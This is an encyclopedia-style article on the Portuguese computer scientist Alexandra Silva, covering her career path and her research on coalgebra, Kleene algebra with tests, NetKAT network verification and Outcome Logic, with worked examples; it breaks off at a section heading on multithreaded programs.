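# Alexandra Silva, computer scientist: career, research and honours

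## Education and academic posts

Alexandra Silva (born 1984) is a Portuguese theoretical computer scientist and a professor of computer science at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. She works on the mathematics of checking that programs do what they should. She grew up in Portugal, did her doctoral research in Amsterdam, and held posts in Nijmegen and London before she moved to the United States in 2021.

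Silva describes herself as a professor at Cornell on her website's home page, which has a note from October 2026. She also gives Cornell as her affiliation on two papers, Ferreira, Batz and Silva's *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) and Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues' *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026). Part of her research group still works at University College London (UCL), her previous employer, and she expects to spend some time there in the coming years. The two universities also share a project funded by ARIA, a British research funding agency. At Cornell she is co-organising a meeting on AI and formal methods for January 2027.

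### Verification, automata and regular expressions

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a stated requirement. Testing checks only some of a program's possible runs and can miss faults in the others, whereas a proof covers all of them. CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, gave two examples of the harm software errors can cause in its announcement of Silva's doctorate, *Cum laude for thesis on Kleene Coalgebra to improve software quality* (2011). Software flaws in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine killed several patients in the 1980s, and the Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of a software error. Real systems are usually too complicated to reason about directly, so researchers prove things about a mathematical model of the system, and the proof applies to the real system only as far as the model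 is accurate.

An automaton, one of the simplest models, is a machine with states that reads a word one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For example, a machine might have two states, switching on every $a$ and staying put on every $b$. If it starts in the first state and only the second state accepts, it accepts exactly the words with an odd number of $a$'s, so it accepts $bab$ and rejects $aa$. A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of words and is built from symbols by choice, sequence and repetition. For example, $ab^*c$ stands for an $a$, then any number of $b$'s (possibly none), then a $c$. Finite-state automata and regular expressions describe exactly the same sets of words, a result called Kleene's theorem after the American logician Stephen Kleene. The two-state machine above corresponds to $b^*a(b^*ab^*a)^*b^*$.

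The symbols can also stand for steps of a program. In their lecture notes *Kleene Algebra*, Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025) write a loop that computes an integer square root as $\mathtt{init}\cdot(\mathtt{guard}\cdot\mathtt{incr})^*\cdot\mathtt{validate}$. The program sets a counter to zero, repeatedly checks that it can still grow and adds one, then checks that it has grown far enough. One can then find out whether two programs behave alike by asking whether their expressions are equivalent, and Silva has been working on versions of that question since her doctorate.

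### Minho and the doctorate, 2001–2010

Silva set out to study mathematics. In *Maths and Computing Awardee 2020*, a profile for Suffrage Science, an award scheme for women in science, she told Pallister (2021) that she had expected to teach mathematics in schools or analyse models in industry. Jobs for mathematicians were scarce in Portugal, so she took a double degree in mathematics and computer science to improve her chances, and found she enjoyed computer science more.

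Silva took a five-year degree at the University of Minho, in Braga, and completed it in May 2006, according to *About Me*, the biographical page of her website. *CV* (Silva, 2022) gives September 2001 as the starting date, which fits a five-year course, but this version is a copy on a document-sharing site, so the date is less certain. *CV* is also the only source for an exchange term at the University of Bristol from September 2003 to February 2004, when she mainly studied group theory, data analysis and computer graphics. She finished at Minho with an average of 19 out of 20, which she says was the best in any degree at the university.

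José Nuno Oliveira and Joost Visser supervised her final project, *Strong Types for Relational Data Stored in Databases or Spreadsheets*. She worked closely with Visser for six months. In *Interview with Alexandra Silva, Recipient of the 2017 Presburger Award* (2017), she called him a great inspiration and said that he taught her the basic principles of research. She said she decided to pursue a PhD after this "very happy research project".

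Silva gave Pallister a more casual account less than four years later. She said she was thinking about a job in industry when a colleague who had just started a PhD in Amsterdam invited her to visit for a few days, and "completely by chance" she started one too. In her 2017 answers, she did not mention this colleague and said that Luís Barbosa, a computer scientist at Minho, had motivated her to go abroad for a PhD and to ask Jan Rutten, a researcher at CWI, to be her advisor.

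Both accounts can be true, since a colleague's invitation would explain why she looked at Amsterdam and Barbosa's advice would explain why she approached Rutten. They differ on how much of it was accident, and Silva's CV favours the less accidental version. It lists a seminar talk at CWI in April 2005, a year before she graduated and eighteen months before she began her doctorate. If the date is right, she had spoken at the institute well before she had to choose between industry and a PhD, and "by chance" probably describes how the move felt. The talk may even have been the visit that the colleague arranged.

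She began her doctorate in October 2006, according to her CV. A personal grant from the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia, Portugal's science foundation, paid for it. Rutten supervised her with Marcello Bonsangue of Leiden University. The thesis, *Kleene Coalgebra*, presents a general method for producing specification languages, and laws for reasoning in them, from a description of the type of system.

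Silva defended her thesis on the morning of 21 December 2010 at Radboud University Nijmegen, and the examining committee awarded the degree cum laude. CWI, by then her employer, called this "highly exceptional" in computer science. That afternoon, Silva, Barbosa and Dexter Kozen gave talks in the same building at a *Workshop on Kleene Coalgebra* (2010). Kozen is a Cornell professor and an authority on Kleene algebra, the equational laws of choice, sequence and repetition.

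Silva did her doctoral research at CWI, but her degree is from Radboud. CWI's repository record for her thesis, *Kleene coalgebra* (2010), lists Radboud as the degree grantor, Rutten as promotor (the supervisor with formal responsibility for the thesis) and Bonsangue as copromotor. CWI is a research institute, and in the Netherlands universities award doctorates, so a PhD student at CWI needs a university to examine the thesis and a professor to act as promotor. Short biographies do not always make clear where her doctorate comes from. *Alexandra Silva*, on the French academic video platform Canal-U, describes her as a PhD student at CWI and does not mention Radboud as the place of her degree.

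Rutten is the obvious link between CWI and Radboud University in Nijmegen. *Non-Deterministic Kleene Coalgebras*, a July 2010 paper by Silva, Bonsangue and Rutten, lists only CWI as Silva's affiliation, but lists CWI, VU Amsterdam and Radboud for Rutten. This explains how Radboud could award the degree, but not why it was chosen over VU Amsterdam. CWI's announcement six months later listed only CWI and Radboud for Rutten, which may mean that Radboud had become his main university.

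### Amsterdam, Ithaca and Nijmegen, 2010–2015

Silva's time as a PhD student ended in September 2010. That month, before receiving her degree, she became a postdoctoral researcher in the Foundations of Software Engineering group at CWI, where she started to build tools for the framework in her thesis. According to Silva, the post ended in August 2011.

Later profiles describe this year differently. Pallister writes that Silva completed a postdoc at Cornell after her PhD. The Canal-U biography also says she was a postdoc at Cornell, under Kozen, and mentions CWI only for the PhD. But in *Bio*, a page she wrote while teaching at Nijmegen, Silva places the postdoc at CWI and says she "spent some wonderful months" visiting Kozen at Cornell. Her current page, *About Me*, contains both versions. She opens it by saying that she did a postdoc at Cornell "exactly 10 years before joining as faculty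 in 2021", then three paragraphs later describes the post at CWI and the months visiting Kozen.

The early version is better for a chronology because it is closer to the events, gives months, names a research group, and agrees with CWI, which described her in January 2011 as one of its own postdocs. The later wording is a natural shorthand, since in 2017 she counted Kozen among her advisors alongside Rutten and Bonsangue. But it suggests that Cornell employed her, and the evidence from the time points to a CWI post with a long stay in Ithaca. No source gives exact dates for the stay, but spring 2011 is a fair guess, because her "exactly 10 years" puts it in 2011 and her CV lists a seminar talk at Cornell that April, between one near Paris in March and one in Reykjavik in June.

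Silva was a tenured assistant professor at Radboud from September 2011 to August 2015, in the Foundations group of its Institute for Computing and Information Science. According to her CV, she taught courses on languages and automata and on computational complexity every year from 2012 to 2014, and in some of those years also taught coalgebra, algorithms and data structures, and a course called *Wat is Informatica?* ("What is computer science?").

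She kept her earlier connections. She was a member of HASLab, the High-Assurance Software Laboratory at Minho, and her slides for a talk in May 2013, *Coalgebra* (Silva, 2013), still listed CWI alongside Radboud as her affiliation. Kozen visited her in turn, for two months in 2012 and a whole semester in 2014.

Silva's interest in automata learning, which means working out an automaton for an unknown system from its responses to queries, began at Radboud University in Nijmegen. In *Interview with Alexandra Silva*, she recalled that Frits Vaandrager "planted the seed" when she joined in 2011, but said it was four years before she "really saw the light", in 2015, at the end of her time at Radboud.

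### London and Cornell, from 2015

The start of Silva's UCL post is the hardest date to establish. She gives the month she left Radboud but not the month she arrived in London. A catalogue note on Canal-U lists her as a senior lecturer at UCL who sat on a thesis jury at the University of Lyon in 2016. Her CV lists one Lyon examination that year, in October, so she had reached UCL by then at the latest. She probably arrived in the autumn of 2015, since none of her biographies lists another post between Radboud and UCL. In November 2015 she gave seminars at Queen Mary and Royal Holloway, two other colleges of the University of London, but this is only weak evidence that she had moved, because she gave seminars all over Europe.

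In June 2017, Silva was a senior lecturer at UCL, a British grade below professor. By February 2021, when Pallister published her profile, she was Professor of Algebra, Semantics, and Computation, a Royal Society Wolfson Fellow and a member of the Programming Principles, Logic and Verification group. She also has the title of professor in an undated biography on Canal-U, where the latest prize listed is from 2018. This may mean she was promoted in the earlier part of that period, although people do not always keep such lists up to date.

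Silva writes that she joined the Cornell faculty in 2021, but the month is uncertain. Pallister still placed her at UCL that February, and her CV lists her first Cornell course, Discrete Structures, in 2021 and Advanced Programming Languages in 2022. The department already knew her well from her months with Kozen and from her talks at its colloquium in August 2017 and October 2020 and at another Cornell seminar in April 2020. She has since taught CS 6861, Cornell's course on Kleene algebra, from lecture notes she wrote with Kappé and Wagemaker.

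## Mathematical work on automata and program equivalence

Most of Silva's theorems help determine whether two descriptions of a system specify the same behaviour. In her thesis, *Kleene Coalgebra*, she developed a single method that covers many kinds of system. Her later work with Dexter Kozen and others applies the same mathematics to programs, where checking equivalence efficiently matters more.

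### Automata as coalgebras

Proving Kleene's theorem (1956) requires converting any finite automaton into a regular expression and any regular expression into a finite automaton. Coalgebra makes both conversions short and extends them to other machines.

A coalgebra is a set of states $S$ with a map $S \to G(S)$. Here $G$ is the type of the system, which fixes what one can observe at a state and where the system can go next. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, and its map is

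$$S \to 2 \times S^A,$$

where $A$ is the alphabet, $2$ is the set $\{0,1\}$ and $S^A$ is the set of functions from $A$ to $S$. The map gives each state a bit, which is 1 if the state accepts, and a function from symbols to next states. Other choices of $G$ give other machines. If $G(S) = (\mathcal{P}_\omega S)^A$, where $\mathcal{P}_\omega S$ is the collection of finite subsets of $S$, then each symbol leads to a finite set of possible next states. This is a labelled transition system, a standard model of nondeterminism (choices that the program does not control and that have no fixed probability).

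Regular expressions form a coalgebra too. In 1964 Janusz Brzozowski published the idea of the derivative of an expression by a symbol, which describes what can follow that symbol at the start of the expression's words. Each expression is a state, its derivatives give its transitions, and its bit is 1 if the expression matches the empty word.

For example, $E = (b + ab^*a)^*$ describes the words over $\{a,b\}$ with an even number of $a$'s. Reading $b$ completes one round of the outer loop, so the remaining expression is $E$ again. Reading $a$ stops partway through $ab^*a$, so the remaining expression is $b^*aE$, or $F$ for short. From $F$, reading $b$ gives $F$ again and reading $a$ gives $E$. No further expressions appear, so the automaton has two states.

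| State | Accepts? | After $a$ | After $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | yes | $F$ | $E$ |
| $F$ | no | $E$ | $F$ |

To go back from the automaton to an expression, one reads the rows as equations, with 1 standing for the empty word:

$$E \equiv aF + bE + 1, \qquad F \equiv aE + bF.$$

The equation $x \equiv rx + s$ has the unique solution $x \equiv r^*s$ if $r$ does not describe the empty word, so $F \equiv b^*aE$. Substituting this into the other equation gives $E \equiv (ab^*a + b)E + 1$, so $E \equiv (b + ab^*a)^*$, the original expression. In her thesis, Silva solves the equations for this automaton in two ways. One gives $(b+ab^*a)^*$ for the accepting state, and the other gives $b^*a(ab^*a+b)^*ab^* + b^*$. The two expressions are equivalent, though this is not immediately obvious.

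One way to prove such an equivalence is to find a bisimulation, a relation that pairs two states only if they have the same bit and each symbol leads from them to states that are also paired. Paired states accept the same words. A computer can look for a bisimulation by starting from one pair, following every symbol, and stopping when it finds a mismatch or runs out of new pairs. Silva (2011), in *Coalgebra at the CWI*, used two flowchart programs to show the advantage of this method. The algebraic proof of their equivalence was long and took ingenuity, while the proof by bisimulation was fully automatic.

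Derivatives must be simplified to produce a finite automaton. Those of $(a^*)^*$, for example, keep getting longer, although they all describe the same words. Silva shows that deleting repeated terms from sums is enough to keep the number of derivatives finite. With that rule alone, $(ab+b)^*ba$ gives an automaton with 14 states. Three more simplifications, such as replacing $1r$ by $r$, reduce this to five, the minimum.

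### What the type of a system determines

In *Stellingen*, the list of propositions accompanying her thesis, Silva named four things that the type $G$ provides by itself: a notion of equivalence, a universal domain of behaviours, a language for specifying systems, and axioms for reasoning in that language. For deterministic automata, the universal domain is the collection of all sets of words. The notion of equivalence and the universal domain were already standard in 2010, and Silva counted the language and the axioms as her main contributions.

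She derives the language from the structure of $G$. Each ingredient of the type, such as a product or a collection of finite subsets, brings its own notation and its own axioms. The general language has no Kleene star. It has an operator $\mu$ that names a state so that the expression can refer back to it. In a simplified notation, the automaton above becomes

$$\mu E.\, 1 \oplus a(\mu F.\, a(E) \oplus b(F)) \oplus b(E).$$

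State $E$ is accepting. Reading $a$ switches the automaton between $E$ and $F$, and reading $b$ leaves it in the same state.

The thesis's main result is an analogue of Kleene's theorem for this language, together with sound and complete axioms, from which one can prove every true equivalence and no false ones. The theorem covers locally finite systems, in which each state leads to only finitely many others, though the system as a whole may be infinite. Each state must also have only finitely many possible successors for each symbol.

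Weights and probabilities change the axioms. With ordinary choice, a repeated option adds nothing, so $\varepsilon \oplus \varepsilon \equiv \varepsilon$ for any expression $\varepsilon$. But if two branches each have probability ½ and lead to the same place, deleting one of them loses half the probability. The law has to become

$$p\cdot\varepsilon \oplus p'\cdot\varepsilon \equiv (p+p')\cdot\varepsilon.$$

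Silva therefore had to rework the proofs of Kleene's theorem and of completeness. With weights, states can also have the same behaviour in the universal domain without being bisimilar, whereas for the other types in the thesis the two properties are equivalent.

For deterministic automata and labelled transition systems, the general method recovers earlier results by Kleene, Kozen and Robin Milner, which Silva treated as a sanity check. The clearest new results concern two kinds of probabilistic automata. Previously, stratified systems had a language but no axioms, and Pnueli–Zuck systems had only a language resembling modal logic. These models are specialised, and the greater benefit is probably that the method gives researchers a starting point for studying new types of machine.

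Silva did most of this work with her supervisors, Marcello Bonsangue and Jan Rutten. They began in 2008 with Mealy machines, which produce an output for each input symbol, and extended the results to nondeterministic systems in 2009 and 2010. Filippo Bonchi joined them to study systems with weights and probabilities. *Quantitative Kleene coalgebras* (2011) is the journal version of that work. Dorel Lucanu, Georgiana Caltais and Eugen Goriac implemented a large part of the framework.

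### Why Brzozowski's algorithm works

In 1962, Brzozowski also published a method for minimising an automaton. The first step is to reverse all the arrows, swap the starting and accepting states, and determinise the result. Determinising means using sets of the old states as new states, so that each symbol leads from a new state to exactly one new state, and keeping only the sets that the machine can reach. Reversing and determinising again gives the smallest deterministic automaton for the original set of words, even though no step involves looking for equivalent states to merge.

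In *Brzozowski's Algorithm (Co)Algebraically* (2012), published in a volume for Kozen's sixtieth birthday, Bonchi, Bonsangue, Rutten and Silva explained why Brzozowski's algorithm for minimizing automata works. Helle Hvid Hansen and Prakash Panangaden joined them for a longer version, *Algebra-Coalgebra Duality in Brzozowski's Minimization Algorithm* (2014).

As an example, Bonchi and colleagues take a three-state automaton that accepts the words ending in $a$. It starts in $x$, every $b$ leads to $x$, and every $a$ leads to $y$ or $z$, which both accept, so one of $y$ and $z$ is unnecessary. The reversed automaton accepts the words that begin with $a$. It starts in $p = \{y,z\}$. Reading $a$ leads to $q = \{x,y,z\}$, since all three states have an $a$-arrow into $y$ or $z$, and reading $b$ leads to the empty set, since no state has a $b$-arrow into either. The automaton then stays in that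 state whatever it reads next, so it has three reachable states. The second reversal starts in $\{q\}$. Every $a$ leads to $\{p,q\}$, which accepts, and every $b$ leads to $\{q\}$, so only two states remain.

The explanation uses two maps. One sends each word to the state it leads to from the start:

$$r : A^* \to S.$$

The other sends each state to the set of words it accepts:

$$o : S \to 2^{A^*}.$$

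An automaton is reachable if $r$ hits every state, observable if $o$ sends different states to different sets of words, and minimal if it is both reachable and observable. Reversal replaces $S$ by the collection of its subsets, $2^S$, and reverses the direction of the maps. A map that hits every element becomes one that sends different elements to different values, so the reverse of a reachable automaton is observable.

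This is enough to prove that the algorithm works. The first round gives a reachable automaton for the reversed words. Reversing it gives an observable automaton for the original words. Deleting the unreachable states makes this automaton reachable, and it stays observable because the deletion does not change which words the remaining states accept.

Rudolf Kalman had already found the connection between reachability and observability in control theory, and Michael Arbib and Ernest Manes had carried it into automata theory. Bonchi and colleagues acknowledge that an elementary proof of the algorithm was not very difficult, but argue that it did not really explain why the algorithm works. Their explanation is easier to generalise. Replacing the set $2$ with any set of outputs gives a version for Moore automata, whose states carry outputs, and from this they obtain versions for nondeterministic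 and weighted automata. These versions produce the smallest deterministic Moore automaton, which is not necessarily the smallest nondeterministic or weighted one, and for a weighted automaton it can even be infinite.

The work did not make minimisation faster. Brzozowski's algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, though it often performs well in practice. According to *Minimality Notions via Factorization Systems and Examples* (2022), John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm minimises a deterministic automaton with $n$ states in $O(n \log n)$ time.

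### Kleene algebra with tests and guarded KAT

Kleene algebra consists of laws such as $e + e \equiv e$ and $ee^* + 1 \equiv e^*$, with a rule for solving equations like the ones above. Arto Salomaa gave the first complete set of axioms for regular expressions in 1966. Kozen later found one that stays valid when arbitrary expressions replace the symbols.

Kozen also introduced Kleene algebra with tests (KAT), which adds true-or-false conditions. If $\bar{b}$ means "not $b$", then "if $b$ then $e$ else $f$" becomes $be + \bar{b}f$, and "while $b$ do $e$" becomes $(be)^*\bar{b}$. Silva had already worked on KAT in her thesis, where she extended a method by Gérard Berry and Ravi Sethi for turning regular expressions into automata.

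Checking equivalence in KAT is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and the automaton for an expression of length $n$ can need about $2^n$ states.

Steffen Smolka, Nate Foster, Justin Hsu, Tobias Kappé, Kozen and Silva looked for a useful part of KAT that avoids this complexity. In *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2019), which appeared at the programming languages conference POPL in January 2020, they allow choice and repetition only under a condition. They write $e +_b f$ for "if $b$ then $e$ else $f$", and $e^{(b)}$ for "while $b$ do $e$". The tests then determine what the program does next, so its automaton is deterministic. The automaton needs only one state for each action in the program's text, plus a start state. Two programs are equivalent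 if their automata are bisimilar once transitions that can never lead to acceptance are removed. The whole check takes nearly linear time.

That figure holds for a fixed set of tests. The automaton needs an instruction for every combination of truth values, and $t$ independent tests have $2^t$ combinations, so the running time is nearly linear in the length of the program but can be exponential in the number of tests. This is still an improvement over full KAT, which is PSPACE-complete even without tests.

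One of the laws of guarded KAT is $eg +_b fg \equiv (e +_b f)g$, which lets a programmer take a step that ends both branches of an if-statement and write it once after the statement. Smolka and colleagues apply it to a program that makes $x$ positive and then doubles it, moving the doubling out of both branches. The law holds whatever the actions do. However, neither KAT nor guarded KAT can show by itself that "set $x$ to 1, then set $x$ to 2" is equivalent to "set $x$ to 2", because that depends on what the actions mean.

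Guarded KAT excludes free nondeterministic choice and jumps, such as goto statements and breaks out of several nested loops at once. In 2008, Kozen and Wei-Lung Tseng found a three-state automaton that matches no program built from if-statements and while-loops. Kleene's theorem therefore holds for guarded KAT only if the automata are "well-nested", a condition that rules out such jumps. Smolka and colleagues call the loss modest. Their best evidence comes from NetKAT, a language for computer networks, where they say that guarded programs cover essentially all practical verification problems. This evidence does not establish how much the loss matters for ordinary software, where early exits from loops are common.

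The axioms are harder to complete than those of KAT. Smolka and colleagues include a rule that if $g \equiv eg +_b f$, then $g \equiv e^{(b)}f$, provided that $e$ always performs some action. Without that condition, one could prove that a program that does nothing is equivalent to one that loops forever. Their completeness proof also needs the uniqueness axiom, under which every suitable system of equations has at most one solution. Because it covers systems of any size, it is an infinite family of axioms.

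Nobody has yet shown whether the finite list is enough without it. *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)* (2025) cites several later papers on guarded KAT. Todd Schmid, Kappé, Kozen and Silva studied completeness further, and Kappé, Schmid and Silva found a complete system for programs without the do-nothing instruction "skip". Jan Rooduijn, Kozen and Silva developed a system of cyclic proofs, which can loop back to earlier steps. In *Toward Completeness Theorem for Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2026), an undergraduate thesis that Schmid co-advised, Pham derived the three loop axioms from a single one and proved that any two solutions of the equations for an automaton built from a program are provably equal, but the full problem is still open.

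### Weighted programs and a textbook

Guarded KAT also suits probability better than KAT does, because KAT allows nondeterminism, which is hard to combine with probability. Wojciech Różowski, Kappé, Kozen, Schmid and Silva added probabilistic choice in *Probabilistic Guarded KAT Modulo Bisimilarity* (2023). Van Koevering, Różowski and Silva then allowed more general weights in *Weighted GKAT* (2025). Van Koevering is one of Silva's PhD students at Cornell.

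In weighted guarded KAT, a program can run $e$ with weight $r$ and $f$ with weight $s$. The weight of a run is the product of the weights along it, and the program's weight is the sum across branches, but these operations need not be ordinary multiplication and addition. When the weights are costs, the product is ordinary addition and the sum is the minimum, so the program's weight is the cost of its lowest-cost run.

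Van Koevering and colleagues use a skier as an example. On each day of an $n$-day trip, the skier either rents skis for 1 or buys them for $y$ and stops paying. Renting first and buying later always costs more than buying at once, so those branches can be discarded. The axioms reduce the program to a single step of weight $\min(n,y)$. In another example, where the weights are ordinary numbers, a player tosses a coin repeatedly, winning a dollar for each head and stopping at the first tail. The loop contributes $1 + ½ + ¼ + \dots = 2$, and multiplying by the ½ chance of heads gives expected winnings of one dollar.

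The method needs three conditions on the weights:

- There must be an operation that gives the total weight of repeating a step any number of times, as in the sum above.
- Two weights can add up to zero only if both are zero, which rules out negative numbers.
- If two sums are equal, such as $3+4 = 5+2$, one must be able to split their terms into smaller parts that make up both sums. Here the parts 3, 2 and 2 would do.

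The conditions on sums address the problem that weights caused in Silva's thesis. They guarantee that states with the same behaviour are bisimilar, which the completeness proof requires. The proof also uses the uniqueness axiom, so here too it is an open question whether the axiom is necessary.

Van Koevering and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides whether two programs of total size $n$ are bisimilar in $O(n^3 \log^2 n)$ time, again for a fixed set of tests. This is slower than for guarded KAT, but it is surprising that any algorithm exists, because Daniel Krob proved in 1992 that no algorithm can always tell whether two automata with costs assign the same cost to every word. Bisimilarity avoids this obstacle by comparing programs one step at a time, so it separates some programs that have the same overall results. For example, it can distinguish making a weighted choice before an action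 from making the same choice after it. Silva and five co-authors have since applied weights to networks in a paper at the PLDI conference (2026).

The 2025 textbook *Kleene Algebra*, by Kappé, Silva and Jana Wagemaker, covers the more settled part of this theory. It includes exercises but no new results. Its material comes from one author's PhD thesis and another's lecture notes for a course in Amsterdam and a 2023 summer school. It goes from regular expressions through coalgebra and Kleene's theorem to a full completeness proof for Kleene algebra, then covers KAT and sketches the corresponding proof. Kappé and colleagues open with a messy program, which contains the same subprogram twice and the same test three times, and a tidier version. They expect readers to be able to prove the two equivalent by the end of the book.

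## Work on networks and randomised programs

Silva has applied Kleene algebra mainly to computer networks. She has also helped develop Outcome Logic, a separate proof system for programs that make random choices.

### Networks as expressions

NetKAT is a language based on KAT for describing and checking how a computer network forwards packets, the small units of data it carries. Carolyn Jane Anderson, Nate Foster, Dexter Kozen and four others introduced it in 2014. A year later, Foster, Kozen, Mae Milano, Silva and Laure Thompson published a method that uses derivatives and bisimulation to decide whether two NetKAT programs are equivalent.

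A packet is a record with several fields, such as its destination. One field, $sw$, holds the switch where the packet currently is. The test $sw = 1$ lets through packets at switch 1 and drops all others, and the assignment $sw \leftarrow 2$ moves a packet to switch 2. Choice, sequence and repetition work as in KAT. For example, suppose a network has three switches and forwards packets only from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. One step of this network is

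$$net = (sw = 1)\cdot(sw \leftarrow 2) + (sw = 2)\cdot(sw \leftarrow 3),$$

and $net^*$ is any number of steps. To find out whether a packet can get from switch 3 to switch 1, one checks the equivalence

$$(sw = 3)\cdot net^* \cdot (sw = 1) \equiv \bot,$$

where $\bot$ is the program that drops every packet. The equivalence holds, so no packet can make the journey. The network has no rule for packets at switch 3, so such a packet can only take zero steps, and it then fails the final test. With 1 and 3 swapped, the equivalence fails, because two steps take a packet from 1 to 3.

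Other questions take the same form. If two customers share equipment, one can check that their networks are isolated by testing whether $net_1^* + net_2^* \equiv (net_1 + net_2)^*$. If a packet could cross from one network into the other, the right-hand side would include a mixed route that the left-hand side lacks. An instruction called $\mathtt{dup}$ records the packet at each step, so the check compares whole routes, not only where packets start and finish.

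NetKAT covers the data plane, the part of a network that moves packets according to forwarding tables, but not the control plane, which computes those tables. A proof therefore applies to one set of tables and assumes that the switches follow them.

### KATch and automata learning

NetKAT programs are hard to check mainly because their alphabet has one symbol for every possible packet, and the number of possible packets grows exponentially with the number of fields. *KATch* (Moeller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), which Silva co-authored, presents a tool of the same name that handles packets in groups. The tool uses diagrams that test and change one field at a time, so packets that the network treats alike share a path. When two programs differ, it can also work backwards to list every input packet that exposes the difference.

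Moeller and colleagues tested KATch on the Internet Topology Zoo, a public collection of 261 layouts of real networks with 4 to 754 nodes. They generated the routes themselves, using shortest paths between every pair of nodes. They compared KATch with Frenetic, an earlier NetKAT system that includes the 2015 method, and with APKeep, a specialised tool for checking networks. The table gives times in seconds for four of the networks, first for checking whether one node can reach another and then for checking every pair.

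| Network | KATch, one pair | Frenetic, one pair | KATch, all pairs | APKeep, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belnet | 0.01 | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Deltacom | 0.18 | 2,087.34 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cogentco | 0.53 | 18,910.82 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| Kentucky Data Link | 9.87 | out of memory | 19.44 | 110.92 |

On Cogentco, KATch took about half a second and Frenetic took more than five hours. On Kentucky Data Link, the largest network, Frenetic exceeded a 200 GB memory limit, while KATch needed less than 1 GB. The comparison with APKeep is less conclusive because APKeep was faster than KATch on some small networks and slower on large ones, and it also supports features that these tests did not use, such as address translation and updating its results as the network changes.

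The team checked KATch for errors by running it and Frenetic on hundreds of thousands of pairs of random programs and comparing the answers. This revealed a bug in Frenetic. The team also had to correct a mistake in a procedure in the paper's appendix and in its correctness proof.

KATch needs a description of the network. When none exists, automata learning can supply one. Once a learning algorithm has an automaton that fits the system's responses so far, it searches for an input on which the automaton and the system disagree, and uses each disagreement to improve the automaton. In *Active Learning of Symbolic NetKAT Automata*, Moeller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to unknown networks. They proved their algorithms sound and tested a prototype on a standard benchmark. In practice, a learned model can still be wrong if the search misses a disagreement.

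### One kind of statement for correctness and bugs

Outcome Logic is a proof system whose statements describe the collection of results a program may produce, including their probabilities. Silva developed it with Noam Zilberstein, then at Cornell, and others. It generalises Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A statement in Hoare logic has the form $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ and means that if $P$ is true before program $C$ runs, $Q$ is true of every result.

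Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Logic*, used a program with two instructions to show what Hoare logic lacks:

$$x := \mathtt{malloc}();\quad [x] \leftarrow 1.$$

The first instruction tries to allocate memory, and the second stores the number 1 there. If the allocation fails, $x$ is null and the second instruction crashes the program. Hoare logic can prove that the program either stores 1 or crashes, but this is also true of a program that always stores 1, so it does not prove that there is a bug.

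In Outcome Logic one can prove that the results satisfy

$$(\mathrm{ok}: x \mapsto 1) \oplus (\mathrm{er}: x = \mathrm{null}).$$

Here "ok" marks a normal ending, "er" marks a crash, and $x \mapsto 1$ means the memory at $x$ holds 1. The symbol $\oplus$ means the collection of results divides into two nonempty parts, one for each side, so a crash is possible. A tool that only reports bugs can shorten the statement to $(\mathrm{er}: x = \mathrm{null}) \oplus \top$, which means the program can crash and may also do other things.

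Suppose a programmer fixes the bug by storing 1 only if $x$ is not null. One can then prove $(\mathrm{ok}: x \mapsto 1) \oplus (\mathrm{ok}: x = \mathrm{null})$. The two parts make up the whole collection, and neither contains a crash, so the new program never crashes. One can therefore use the same kind of statement to prove that the first program has a bug and that the second does not.

Peter O'Hearn had proposed a different solution in 2019, Incorrectness Logic, in which every result that a statement describes must be reachable. This can prove that a crash is possible, but it cannot rule out results that the statement doesn't mention. For example, a correct program for shuffling a list can produce every ordering of the list and nothing else. Hoare logic can express that the program produces nothing else, and Incorrectness Logic can express that every ordering is possible, but Outcome Logic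 can express both in one statement. It can also express the bug in a shuffle that never produces a certain ordering, which Incorrectness Logic cannot, because the fault is a missing good result. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that any false statement in Outcome Logic can be disproved using the same logic.

The first version could handle loops only by unrolling them a limited number of times. Zilberstein (2024) added rules for loops with no fixed limit in a longer article with the same main title, *Outcome Logic*. He also attached a weight to each result, much as weighted guarded KAT does. A weight can be a probability, or 1 for a possible result and 0 for an impossible one, so the same rules cover random and nondeterministic programs. The rules are relatively complete, meaning that they can prove every true statement if one can already tell which conditions imply which others.

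### Randomness with an adversary

These versions cover either randomness or nondeterminism, but not both in the same program. Distributed systems often have both, because the processes draw random numbers and something outside the program decides which process runs next. Researchers usually reason about such a program by imagining an adversary who makes all the nondeterministic choices, and proving that the program works whatever the adversary does.

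The result can depend on whether the program or the adversary chooses first. Suppose a program flips a fair coin $x$ and the adversary chooses a bit $y$. If the adversary chooses first, $x$ and $y$ match with probability exactly ½. If the coin flip comes first, the adversary can see it and make them match with any probability from 0 to 1. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), by Zilberstein, Kozen, Silva, and Joseph Tassarotti of New York University, introduced a version of the logic that can prove both facts.

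One of their examples adapts John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. One flips the coin twice, takes the first flip if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If heads has probability $p$, then heads–tails and tails–heads both have probability $p(1-p)$, so the result is fair. Zilberstein and colleagues let an adversary change the bias before each round, anywhere between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. They proved that the result is still fair, since both flips in a round have the same bias. Each round produces a result with probability at least $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 18% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the program stops with probability 1.

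Nondeterminism can also stand for a decision that the programmer has left open. In another example, a program looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables. It repeatedly picks a condition that its current guess breaks and redraws those three variables at random. At least one of the three must have differed from any given solution, and with probability at least 1/8 all three now match it, which brings the guess closer to that solution. If a solution exists, the program therefore finds one with probability 1. The adversary picks which broken condition to redraw, so the proof covers every rule for picking one.

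### Programs with several threads

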